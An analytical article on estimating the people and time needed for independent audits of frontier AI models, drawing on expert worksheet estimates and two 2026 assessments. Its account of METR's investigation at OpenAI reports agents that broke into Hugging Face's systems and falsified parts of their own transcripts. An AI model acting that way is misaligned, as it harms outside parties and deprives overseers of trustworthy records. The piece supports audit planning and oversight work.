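# Estimating the staff and time needed for third-party audits of frontier AI models

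## What is a third-party audit of a frontier AI model, and how is its effort measured?

A third-party audit of a frontier AI model is an examination of a developer's models, security or governance by people independent of the developer, ending in a judgement against stated claims or standards. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art. Outside inspectors have long examined company accounts, aircraft and medical devices in this way, but the practice is new in AI. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to have deep access to confidential information, wrote that auditing in their sense did not yet exist as of December 2025. They did count a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, among the first audits at the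 lowest of their four grades of assurance. METR had reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

Third-party audits are already in demand. In late September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary document at the White House, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes its pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators, though CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists funding, access and reporting lines as open questions. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that an EU code of practice sets out cases in which developers need independent assessments, and that many assessor organisations are small. Meeting these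 commitments requires knowing how many people an audit occupies and for how long, but there are almost no reliable public records of this. Developers usually hire evaluators under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues found that public reports often leave out the methods and sometimes even the evaluator's name. Planners therefore have to work from estimates. The most detailed public estimate, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), is based on eleven responses to a worksheet sent to experts.

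### What an audit is not

Developers test their own models before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual process in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An internal team checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with building a biological weapon, and then whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A third-party auditor might run the same tests, but the conclusion would then come from someone whose employer is not trying to release the model.

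Developers also hire external specialists to add expertise or staff to their internal testing teams. A biologist who designs a test for such a team does work that looks just like an auditor's and takes as long, but it isn't an audit because she doesn't deliver an independent judgement. Anyone collecting figures on audit effort will find a lot of this work and has to decide whether to count it.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Typically, researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. The results are evidence for an audit, but they can be narrow. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Brundage and colleagues describe how even a correct test result can mislead. The developer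 may run another version of the model internally, with broader permissions than the public one. Engineers may relax a filter or connect a new tool the week after the test. The public product may be well defended while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are stored on a poorly guarded server. An auditor has to look into all of this, so an evaluation accounts for only part of the hours an audit takes.

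In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the written rules by which it intends to keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published such a framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). A company with lax rules could pass, because judging the rules themselves is the task of a separate adequacy review. Homewood and colleagues chose the word "review" because audits tend to follow more formal procedures and give a higher level of assurance. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, an auditor checks a company against its own policies, regulation and industry best practice. A compliance review can thus be one component of an audit, requiring less work than the whole audit.

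The term "audit" has no settled definition, and estimates of the effort involved depend on which definition is used. Stein and colleagues use it broadly enough to include exploratory evaluations and monitoring, so their figures are not estimates of the effort needed for the deep, company-wide examination that Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

### Four kinds of work in three steps

The worksheet behind the estimate splits an audit into four kinds of work. Governance work covers how the company is run; one task is to set out its risks in a matrix of likelihood and impact, along with its countermeasures and emergency procedures. Data work covers the material that went into the model; an auditor might assess whether the training data are representative, biased or full of private information. In the security audit, specialists try to break into the developer's systems (a penetration test),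 much as someone trying to steal the model's weights would. In the model audit, one task is for experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to question the model over a long period, looking for specific dangerous capabilities. Stein and colleagues include data work under governance in the main text of their paper, which leaves three kinds. They exclude products that other firms build on the model.

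Each kind of work has three steps: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it. Stein and colleagues illustrate them with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The auditor first selects or builds a benchmark that fits the risk, which may take knowledge of the model, testing methods and a subject such as biological weapons. The auditor then runs the model on the benchmark. This may take substantial engineering effort, because someone has to prepare the dataset and make the testing software work with the model. Finally, the auditor judges the scores, decides whether further tests or corrections are necessary, and writes the report.

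The worksheet has entries for collecting evidence, judging it and managing the project, but none for developing the audit. This omission matters little if auditors use an off-the-shelf benchmark, but development could be the largest item if they are testing for a threat that nobody has tested before. Auditors can reuse what they develop on the next model, so it would be wrong to count all of that work towards the first audit.

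### People, work and calendar time

One full-time equivalent (FTE) is a staffing level equal to one person employed full time. Multiplying FTE by months gives the amount of work in person-months, so half an FTE for two months is one person-month. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of the audit to its report, however many people work on it.

The size of an auditing body's staff is easy to confuse with the effort a single audit takes. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies in large jurisdictions may need hundreds of employees for auditing, which describes a standing workforce. An agency with 100 FTE has at most 1,200 person-months available in a year, before subtracting holidays and training, while a single audit that occupies 100 people for one month uses 100 person-months.

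Audits that take the same total effort can differ in the skills they draw on and how soon they finish. Four people working for three weeks and one person working for twelve both put in 12 person-weeks, or about 2.8 person-months. The team of four can include a biologist and a penetration tester, and it can report before a release date three weeks away. The lone auditor needs no team meetings and knows the whole case, but probably lacks half the team's skills, and the developer may have changed the system by week twelve. Brundage and colleagues warn that system changes can make parts of an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

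The example also assumes that four people can finish in a quarter of the time, which is rarely true. Suppose one person has to do 3 of the 12 person-weeks in sequence, such as agreeing the scope, weighing the evidence and then writing the report. The other 9 divide evenly among the team. With *n* people, the audit takes 3 + 9/*n* weeks.

| People | Elapsed time | Staff time if everyone stays on the audit throughout |
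|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 weeks | 12 person-weeks |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 18 person-weeks |
| 9 | 4 weeks | 36 person-weeks |

The team of four would need five and a quarter weeks rather than three, and no team, however large, could finish in less than three. Using a larger team to finish sooner also takes more staff time, because the others sit idle while one person does the sequential part. A well-run firm would lend them to another audit, if it has one. The formula also underestimates the time needed because it leaves out coordination. Nine people form 36 pairs who may need to talk to each other, compared with six pairs in a team of four.

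Some of an audit's calendar time involves little auditing, because the developer has to grant access, its staff have to answer questions, and its lawyers may have to clear documents. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a company decides on a release. The auditors cannot retest a safeguard until the developer's engineers have repaired it, and hiring more auditors does not speed up the repairs. Extra auditors also cannot shorten a study of how people use a model over a month.

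Elapsed time cannot be converted into person-months without a headcount. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their lowest grade of assurance to last from a few weeks to a few months, and one at the next grade to last months at least, but they do not say how many people would work on either.

Estimates of audit effort also depend on whose hours are counted. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review takes up the time of the developer's managers, lawyers and interviewed employees as well as the reviewer's. The worksheet of Stein and colleagues seems to mix the two, since one of its tasks, updating documentation in response to the audit's findings, looks like the developer's job. Developers should include their own staff's work when budgeting for an audit, but regulators should leave it out when estimating how many auditors to hire.

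### What the auditor may see

Access levels describe how much of the model and the company the auditor can examine. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes all the internals, including the weights. Outside-the-box access covers the company's documents, data, logs and staff.

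The line between black-box and grey-box access is not clearly defined. Brundage and colleagues count a model's intermediate reasoning steps as grey-box material in their glossary, but list them alongside black-box access when describing their lowest grade of audit. Two evaluators who both report "black-box" work may therefore have seen different things. Effort figures should still include the access label, because access determines which tasks are possible. In the worksheet, Stein and colleagues pair automated benchmarks with black-box access, and some of the more in-depth tests of capabilities and tendencies with white-box access.

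### Numbers from judgement

When measurements are missing, researchers can use expert elicitation, which means collecting quantitative judgements from experts by a set procedure, such as giving them all the same worksheet of tasks. The answers are informed opinions, mostly about audits that have never taken place. How far to trust them depends on the experts' track record with similar questions and on how the researchers asked for the estimates.

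In a careful procedure, experts give a range as well as a best guess. An 80% interval is a range that the expert believes has an 80% chance of containing the true value. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about eight of every ten such intervals will contain it. Stein and colleagues call their ranges "80% confidence intervals", which in statistics usually means ranges computed from a sample of measurements. They had no sample of audits, so it is safer to read their ranges as statements of belief.

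Multiplying such ranges together can overstate the uncertainty in the total work. Suppose an expert gives 80% intervals of two to four people and three to six weeks. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends yields 6 to 24 person-weeks, which is probably too wide for an 80% interval because the smallest team and the shortest duration seldom coincide by chance. If headcount and duration vary independently, and each follows a log-normal distribution (a common choice for quantities that can overrun by a multiple), the 80% interval is about 7 to 20 person-weeks. The interval is narrower still if small teams tend to take longer. But if a difficult model requires both more people and more weeks, 6 to 24 may be about right. A reader can't determine which case applies from a worksheet that records only the two separate ranges.

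## How much staff time did experts estimate?

Stein and colleagues used two methods to estimate how many auditors a government would need. The top-down estimate starts from the number of staff at regulators in comparable industries, and the bottom-up estimate adds up the effort each task in an audit takes. For the latter, they sent a worksheet of tasks to specialists in AI auditing and received eleven responses: three from AI developers, three from regulators' teams that audit advanced AI, two from universities and three from nonprofits that do such audits.

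The experts estimated how many people, how much time, and what access each task needs in an audit of one model. A major update before release, such as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 or from Claude 2 to Claude 3, counts as a separate model. Counting this way probably overstates the work for some updates, since an auditor who examined Claude 2 would already know the company and have most of the tools.

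Stein and colleagues give two sets of estimates. The status-quo estimates describe audits in the first half of 2024. The high-criticality estimates describe audits one to three years later, roughly from early 2025 to mid-2027, and apply only if "criticality" is high. Criticality is high in an industry when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, checking a company's claims is costly and the information involved is sensitive. Stein and colleagues leave open whether advanced AI will meet this condition, so their high-criticality figures describe a possible scenario rather than a forecast. In the published conference version, they call their capacity estimates "initial, rough approximations" that require more dedicated research.

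### How eleven answers became one range

Stein and colleagues do not report how many experts received the worksheet, so readers can't calculate the response rate. They also don't say how many experts gave numbers for each task. Some responses were qualitative, so a given range could be based on eleven estimates or on three. The individual answers aren't published, even anonymously, so readers can't see whether employees of AI developers gave lower figures than the regulators and nonprofits who would do the audits.

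The most important omission is the rule for combining the experts' answers. Suppose three experts estimate the staff needed for a month of testing, and their 80% intervals are 10–25, 20–50 and 40–100 people. Taking the lowest low end and the highest high end gives 10–100. Taking the median of each end gives 20–50, and averaging each end gives about 23–58. All three methods are defensible, but only the first produces a tenfold range, even though each expert's high end is two and a half times the low end.

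The published range for the largest tasks is 10–100 people. If every expert gave a range about that wide, they were all very unsure how much work the task involves. If they gave narrow ranges that barely overlapped, they may have imagined different tasks, such as a test for a single type of weapon and a test for every type. Stein and colleagues could have resolved that disagreement by defining the task more tightly and asking again, but real uncertainty about the work would have remained.

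The same range of 10–100 appears for four quite different tasks, from questioning a model about weapons to running pilot studies of its effects on society. Many of the experts may have answered in powers of ten, or Stein and colleagues may have rounded the merged answers. Either way, it is safest to read "10–100" as "tens of people, conceivably a hundred" rather than as exact limits.

### The estimates for each task

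Nearly all the effort goes into examining the model itself. The table gives the high-criticality estimates for this part of the audit. The last column gives person-months, which are the number of people multiplied by the time in months, with 52/12 weeks to a month.

| Model evaluation task | Estimate | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting the model's training and design | 1–2 FTE for 1 month | 1–2 |
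| Running automated benchmarks | 1–3 FTE for 1 week | 0.2–0.7 |
| Trying to induce bad behaviour with prompts containing a few examples | 2–5 FTE for 1 week | 0.5–1.2 |
| Expert red-teaming (specialists probe the model for dangerous capabilities) | 10–100 FTE for 1 month | 10–100 |
| Propensity elicitation, such as tests for deception or self-replication | 10–100 FTE for 1 month | 10–100 |
| Studies and monitoring of how people use the model | 10–100 FTE for 1 month | 10–100 |
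| Studies of its wider effects on society | 10–100 FTE for 1 month | 10–100 |
| Judging the evidence and making recommendations | 3–20 FTE for 1 month | 3–20 |
| Project management | 2–5 FTE for 1 month | 2–5 |

Experts estimated that one to three people could run the automated benchmarks in a week. They estimated that red-teaming, in which specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons question the model, would take 10 to 100 people a month. The red-teaming is 43 times as much work as the benchmarks if both estimates are at their low ends, and 144 times as much if both are at their high ends.

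A large gap makes sense. The benchmarks on the worksheet, such as SuperGLUE, BIG-Bench and TruthfulQA, already existed, and a computer can put thousands of their questions to the model overnight. A weapons specialist has to think of a question, decide whether the answer would really help somebody build a weapon, and then ask a better question. Examining twice as many routes to a weapon takes her about twice as many hours.

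But the comparison also understates the staff time that benchmarks need, because the worksheet leaves out test development. If six people spent half a year building a benchmark for a new threat, that would take 36 person-months, more than the midpoint (on a ratio scale) of the range for expert red-teaming. If auditors then used the benchmark on twelve models, development would take three person-months per model, still several times the staff time needed to run it. The experts seem to have noticed this problem. In summarising their comments, Stein and colleagues mention large differences in the time needed to set up and interpret evaluations, especially with new methods or high-risk subjects.

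The other parts of the audit look small by comparison:

| Part of the audit | Person-months, adding low ends and high ends |
|---|---|
| Governance | 1.2–8.8 |
| Data | 2.7–9.5 |
| Security | 3.5–9 |
| Model evaluation | 47–429 |

The governance figure excludes updating documents after the audit. The largest governance task, documenting the company's quality management, takes one to three people for two to eight weeks. The two main data tasks are describing where the data came from and checking them for bias, poor coverage and private information. Each task takes one person for one to four months. Security testing takes two to five people for a month.

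The two sets of estimates differ mainly in model evaluation. For early 2024, the experts estimated that studying how people use a model would take fewer than five people for a month, and studying wider social effects would take one to five. Both estimates rise to 10–100 in the high-criticality scenario. The estimate for judging the evidence about the model rises from fewer than two people to between 3 and 20. Security testing goes from "fewer than five" to "two to five", so the upper end does not increase, and data work hardly changes. Penetration testers were already auditing banks and power companies in 2024, so it makes sense that the experts saw less need for growth in security testing than in testing AI models, where the methods were immature.

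### Adding up the tasks

The low estimates for the nine model evaluation tasks add up to 47 person-months, and the high estimates add up to 429. Most of both totals comes from four tasks, each estimated at 10 to 100 person-months, which together account for 40 of the 47 and 400 of the 429.

The 80% interval for the four tasks combined is narrower than 40 to 400 person-months, unless the tasks always overrun together. An 80% interval normally leaves a 10% chance that the true value is below the low end. If the tasks vary independently, the chance that all four take less than 10 person-months each is 0.1^4, or one in ten thousand. Usually one task is unexpectedly easy while another is unexpectedly hard, so the total falls somewhere in the middle.

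To get an actual interval for the total, assume again that each range follows a log-normal distribution. The calculation then goes like this:

1. For one task, the median is the square root of 10 × 100, or about 32 person-months. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(100/10) divided by 2 × 1.2816, or about 0.90.
2. The mean is higher than the median, because a few very large overruns pull it up. It is 32 × exp(0.90²/2), or about 47 person-months. The standard deviation is about 53.
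3. For four independent tasks the means add, giving 189 person-months. The variances also add, so the standard deviation only doubles, to about 105.
4. A log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has an 80% interval of about 85 to 320 person-months.

The last step is an approximation, since a sum of log-normal variables isn't exactly log-normal. Matching the skewness as well gives about 93 to 317, so the approximation changes the result only slightly. Under the same assumptions, the total has about a 95% chance of being between 40 and 400. Including the other five model evaluation tasks, also as independent log-normals, gives an interval of roughly 100 to 340 instead of 47 to 429.

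The tasks are probably not independent. The experts said effort depends partly on the state of the existing infrastructure, the novelty of the capabilities and the depth of the risk areas. Poor testing infrastructure at a developer would slow down both the red-teaming and the propensity tests, and unfamiliar capabilities in a model would make all four tasks harder. If the wide ranges reflect disagreement about how thorough an audit should be, a regulator who insists on thoroughness will push every task towards the high end of its range.

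| How the four tasks vary | 80% interval for their total, in person-months |
|---|---|
| Independently | 85–320 |
| Partly together (correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms) | 58–370 |
| In lockstep | 40–400 |

Adding the endpoints is appropriate only when the times for the tasks are perfectly correlated. Otherwise, the interval should be narrower. I lean towards the middle row, but the worksheet has no way to measure the correlation.

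The mean is 189 person-months in all three cases, so it is more dependable than either end of the range. Adding up the medians gives 126 person-months, a third less, because medians don't reflect the size of occasional large overruns.

The total also depends on whether the tasks overlap. Tests of a model's knowledge of CBRN weapons appear under expert red-teaming, where specialists talk to the model, and again under propensity elicitation, where testers connect the model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. One team could plausibly do both, in which case the total includes some of the work twice.

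The calendar time depends on how many of the tasks run at once. If all four large tasks run in the same month, the auditor needs 40 people at the low ends of the estimates and 400 at the high ends. If they run one after another, 10 to 100 people could do them in four months, provided that the same people have the skills for all four. A biologist who can question a model about pathogens, for example, may be of little help in studying its effects on the labour market.

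### What the figures measure

The totals above assume that each estimate describes an auditor's work on one model. Several of the entries don't fit that description well.

Stein and colleagues define all the estimates as intervals for "both the current and ideal resources" needed to run or judge an audit, and the two can be very different. For example, a nonprofit might have four testers studying how people use a new model, while its director thinks the study ideally needs thirty. The status-quo figure of "fewer than five" could therefore describe the budgets of 2024, and the high-criticality figure of 10–100 could describe what the experts thought a proper study would take. If so, much of the apparent growth between the two sets of estimates is a gap between budget and need that already existed in 2024. Alternatively, the experts may have expected models to become harder to audit. Only in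 that case would a regulator have time to build up staff gradually.

Many of the status-quo entries aren't intervals. "Fewer than five", for example, has no low end, and it is unclear whether five is a firm maximum or a number that one audit in ten would exceed. Some of the high-criticality entries are single numbers, such as one person for the data analysis, although the time for that task is a range.

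For the large model evaluation tasks, by contrast, the estimated number of people has a tenfold range, but the time is always exactly one month. The experts are unlikely to have been so much surer about duration than staffing, particularly since they commented on how much set-up time varies. The column heading for the status quo includes both time and FTE, while the heading for the high-criticality estimates includes only FTE, so the experts may have estimated only future headcounts. If so, "for one month" may just be a way of writing 10–100 person-months. A planner can use the estimate as a quantity of work, but it doesn't show that an auditor could finish expert red-teaming in a month.

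Like updating documents after the audit, the quality management and risk management tasks look like the developer's own work. Quality management, for example, includes documenting the company's roles and internal procedures, its handling of user complaints, and a user manual. An independent auditor would check that a user manual exists and perhaps read it, but the developer would write it. These two tasks make up 3 to 32 of the 5 to 38 person-weeks for governance. Removing them would leave only 2 to 6 person-weeks for judging the evidence, holding interviews and managing the project, which is too little because someone still has to read the documents. The time an auditor needs for a governance audit must therefore lie between the two estimates, but the worksheet doesn't list it separately. The ambiguity matters less for the audit as a whole, because the model evaluation tasks, which are large,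 are clearly work that an outsider could do.

The access labels are uneven too. Stein and colleagues mark data work as needing outside-the-box access. They mark the review of internal procedures and the penetration tests as needing "no access", which presumably means no access to the model, since an auditor has to see a procedure to review it. The entry for expert red-teaming is "(1 or 2)?" (question mark in the original), meaning black-box or grey-box access. Access affects what testers can do in a month, so some of the spread in the staffing figures may come from experts assuming different levels of access.

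In the main text, Stein and colleagues assume that some model or security audits will need up to a dozen auditors to gather evidence about a single threat. The worksheet they refer to for details has up to 100 people for expert red-teaming alone, which is compatible with that figure if the red-teaming covers many threats. If each of the four kinds of CBRN weapon counts as one threat, a dozen auditors per threat makes 48 people, and reaching 100 takes more than eight threats. For security testing, the worksheet has at most five people, fewer than the dozen that the main text allows for a single threat. The estimates would have been much more useful with a count of threats, because a regulator that cares about two threats could then have scaled them down.

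### Comparison with other figures

Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (July 2023) says that, for a similar task, subject specialists and language model experts together need to spend "100+ hours" working with models for one domain. At 173 working hours per month, 100 hours is about 0.6 person-months. The low end of the worksheet's range for expert red-teaming is 10 person-months, or about 1,730 hours, which is 17 times the 100 hours.

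Part of this gap arises because Anthropic's figure is a minimum for one domain, while the worksheet's probably covers several. Four domains at 100 hours each would take 2.3 person-months, which cuts the gap to a factor of about four. Anthropic also counted only the hours spent working with the models after the researchers had drawn up a plan. Its next objective was to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that others could repeat, which would take more time. The worksheet's estimate also assumes high criticality and more capable models. So the low end of 10 person-months looks plausible for a thorough test of several threats. Anthropic's figure doesn't support the high end of 100 person-months (17,300 hours), but doesn't rule it out either, because "100+" hours has no upper limit.

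The durations that Brundage and colleagues give for their lower grades of audit come without headcounts, so they can't serve as a second comparison.

Stein and colleagues used the worksheet to check their top-down estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of auditing staff. The check depends on how many audits the body carries out each year, which they treat as highly uncertain. A body with 300 auditors has at most 3,600 person-months a year. An audit with all four parts takes 54 to 456 person-months per model, so the body could complete anywhere from 7 to 66 full audits a year. Because this range is so wide, and because Stein and colleagues would also leave some of the work, such as most governance audits and the simpler benchmarks, to private firms under public oversight, the worksheet is consistent with almost any staffing level in the hundreds.

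## How much staff time have real assessments taken?

Two assessments from 2026 can be used to check the experts' estimates, because both the number of people and the time they spent have been published. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers three researchers' work at OpenAI's offices over six days. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) describes a smaller exercise, in which one red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic and was told to imagine being an evil version of Claude, the company's model. That exercise contributed to a METR report on what an unreleased model could get away with.

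Older work is harder to use. METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model for their developers, but in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it calls these tests "informal pilots" and asks people not to describe them as auditing. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of this work, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

| Assessment | People | Time | Scope and access | Limits | Person-months |
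|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 3 | 6 days on site; 4 weeks from agreement to publication | Seven questions about one incident; transcripts, message logs and staff | No queries to the main model; OpenAI could redact | 0.8 on site; roughly 2 with writing |
| Red-teamer at Anthropic, 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | What a hostile model could do; worked inside the company | Covers the placement only | 0.7, if full time |
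| METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude | – | – | Trial runs of what an audit might involve | Non-disclosure agreements; too little access | No figure |

The person-month figures assume 21.7 working days per month. Only the on-site figure in the first row comes directly from a reported headcount and number of days. The "roughly 2" depends on assumptions about the writing, and the second row leaves out whoever planned the exercise and wrote up the results.

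Both totals are far below the 10 to 100 person-months that the experts estimated for each of the largest model evaluation tasks. The experts may still be right, because each assessment dealt with a much narrower problem than a full audit, and the investigators at OpenAI had AI do most of their reading.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident, and they published 91 pages on it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR did the work on site. METR took no payment but used one of OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal,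 Cen and Ho call the METR and Redwood analysis the only external investigation of the breach.

On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigators to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included.

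Under the agreement, the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and planned fixes, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An auditor would normally want to know these things. The investigators made findings of fact about one incident and did not judge the company against a standard, so their work is at most a component of an audit as defined so far.

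The investigators had mostly outside-the-box access. They had the agents' message logs and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for more datasets, and they spoke with nine of the company's researchers in some depth. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that nothing OpenAI removed was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

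METR's published timeline lets us separate the days on site from the time spent drafting. The last column below assumes that all three investigators worked every day listed.

| Dates | Place | Work | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | OpenAI | First transcripts and logs; about eight interviews; partial draft | 6 |
| August 1–3 | Off site | Two versions of the report; request for broader data | 9 |
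| August 5–6 | OpenAI | Decoding files, dating events, tracing messages to their senders | 6 |
| August 7 and 13 | Off site | Two further versions; a second data request | 6 |
| August 15–16 | OpenAI | Analysis of a nearly complete set of transcripts | 6 |
| August 17–19 and 21 | Off site | Two more versions | 12 |

The on-site work comes to 18 person-days, or 0.8 person-months. These were probably long days. The first visit ran from 6:30 pm on Wednesday, July 29, to 10 pm that Friday, and the third fell on a weekend. If the investigators worked twelve hours a day, the total would be 216 hours, or 1.25 person-months at ordinary working hours.

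The off-site total is much less certain because the timeline gives dates for the drafts but not the hours worked. Counting full days for all three people would add 27 person-days, for a total of 45, or 2.1 person-months. One person may have done most of the editing, which would make the total lower. The upper limit is 84 person-days, or 3.9 person-months, if all three worked every day from July 30 to publication on August 26. They almost certainly worked less than that, since they spent part of those four weeks waiting. For example, they submitted a version on the night of August 7, and OpenAI sent its comments on August 12.

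Even the ceiling excludes preparation before July 29, any help from colleagues at METR, and the time of OpenAI's staff. Besides the nine researchers who answered questions, OpenAI employees assembled datasets, repeated one of METR's checks on a larger sample, and sent four rounds of comments or redactions. One of them worked with the investigators on the 18.8 million log entries that did not look like messages.

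A headcount of three is also misleading because AI agents did most of the analysis. The investigators had six days, which was too little time to read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, reading them all would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

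METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits, or roughly $22,000 per person-day on site. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit for its model from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. A planner who planned for the same number of staff but left out the computing budget would get a much smaller investigation.

The AI agents were not good substitutes for people. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors. It also says that an investigation like this one would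 have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Both claims are plausible, so the 18 person-days of work gave wide coverage with fairly shallow checking.

### Why time used differs from time needed

The original plan was a single two-day visit, or 6 person-days. METR's account of what the investigators knew after each visit shows how much they would have missed under that plan.

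At the end of the first visit, the assessors had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, and a full set of message logs that arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they were happy to go ahead with what they had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data because collecting the rest would have taken substantial extra time, and it invited them back to resolve their questions about the data they had.

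During their second round of work, the investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three in their transcripts. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but the result was enough to show that they were probably missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched more carefully and found six of the fifteen writers. It also ran the test on a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%.

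OpenAI responded by collecting a much fuller set of transcripts for the third visit. METR estimates that the agents in this set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. On that visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. This mattered for both the reliability of the evidence and the agreed question about concealment. A report based on only the first two visits would have omitted it.

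So the same investigation could have been recorded as 6, 12 or 18 person-days on site, depending on when OpenAI stopped inviting the investigators back. Some work was still unfinished after 18 days. METR says it did not have time to inspect its classification of the agents' motives carefully, and it did not rerun some of its earlier analyses on the full data. Some anecdotes went into the report after the investigators had left the building and could no longer check the transcripts.

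On July 28, the day before it agreed to this investigation, METR published a post on the questions that outside investigators should answer after such an incident and the access they might need. A full investigation would also look for root causes, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish basic facts sooner. If the same three people worked full-time for two months, a full investigation would take 6 person-months, about three times the rough total for the one that took place.

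Records of past assessments tend to understate the time needed when developers set deadlines. Suppose three assessments need 2, 5 and 12 weeks to reach a given standard, but each developer allows only three weeks. The records will show 2, 3 and 3 weeks, an average of 2.7, when the average need was 6.3. A planner should read the two cut-off values, which statisticians call censored observations, as "at least three weeks". Averaging them as if they were complete gives too low an estimate, however many cases there are.

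The time an assessment took can also overstate the time it needed, because an assessor who has a month will usually fill it, partly with work that adds little. Readers can't tell from the number of days alone whether the assessor had too little time or more than enough. If the assessor lists the work left undone, as METR did, readers can judge whether it might have changed the conclusions.

Reusing earlier work also lowers the recorded effort. Six of the seven questions at OpenAI had close counterparts in METR's post of July 28, so much of the scoping was already done. METR had also learned from earlier work how unreliable AI agents are at this kind of analysis. An organisation doing its first investigation would have to do the scoping and learn this for itself, and the 18 person-days include none of that effort. The exercise at Anthropic raises the same issue over a longer period. Wiblin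 said in May 2026 that METR would begin a second round of stress tests within a few months. If the second round takes less time, that will be partly because of what METR learned in the first, so the average of the two rounds would be a poor forecast for a newcomer.

The time an assessment gets depends partly on negotiation with the developer. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information. A reader commenting on the forum version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations. METR, by contrast, praises OpenAI for bringing outsiders in early and for sharing more data when they asked. It stands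 by its conclusions, but says that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it was conscious that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future.

Whether the commenter or METR is right depends largely on the alternative. If OpenAI would have refused an investigation with wider terms, 18 person-days on seven questions was better than nothing, but if a law had required it to accept one, 18 days would look like far too few. Either way, the 18 days are not a measure of how much work the incident required.

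These cases are not enough to tell whether developers are giving outside testers less time than they used to. That would require comparing testing windows for the same kind of assessment on successive models, ideally by the same assessor. At OpenAI, the window grew from two days to six. Even a clear trend toward shorter windows might not mean less testing, because better tools let assessors do more in a day. The investigators' usage limit on OpenAI's model was ten times higher on the third visit than on the first, so they could get through far more material in the same two days. A fair comparison would have to include the computing budget, data and headcount as well as the dates.

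### What codes and guidance say about time

If assessors fit their work to the time allowed, requiring a minimum amount of time could increase the effort they put in. Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum sets no minimum number of days or people. It lets the developers being assessed decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go, based on what is most likely to produce meaningful results given the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications.

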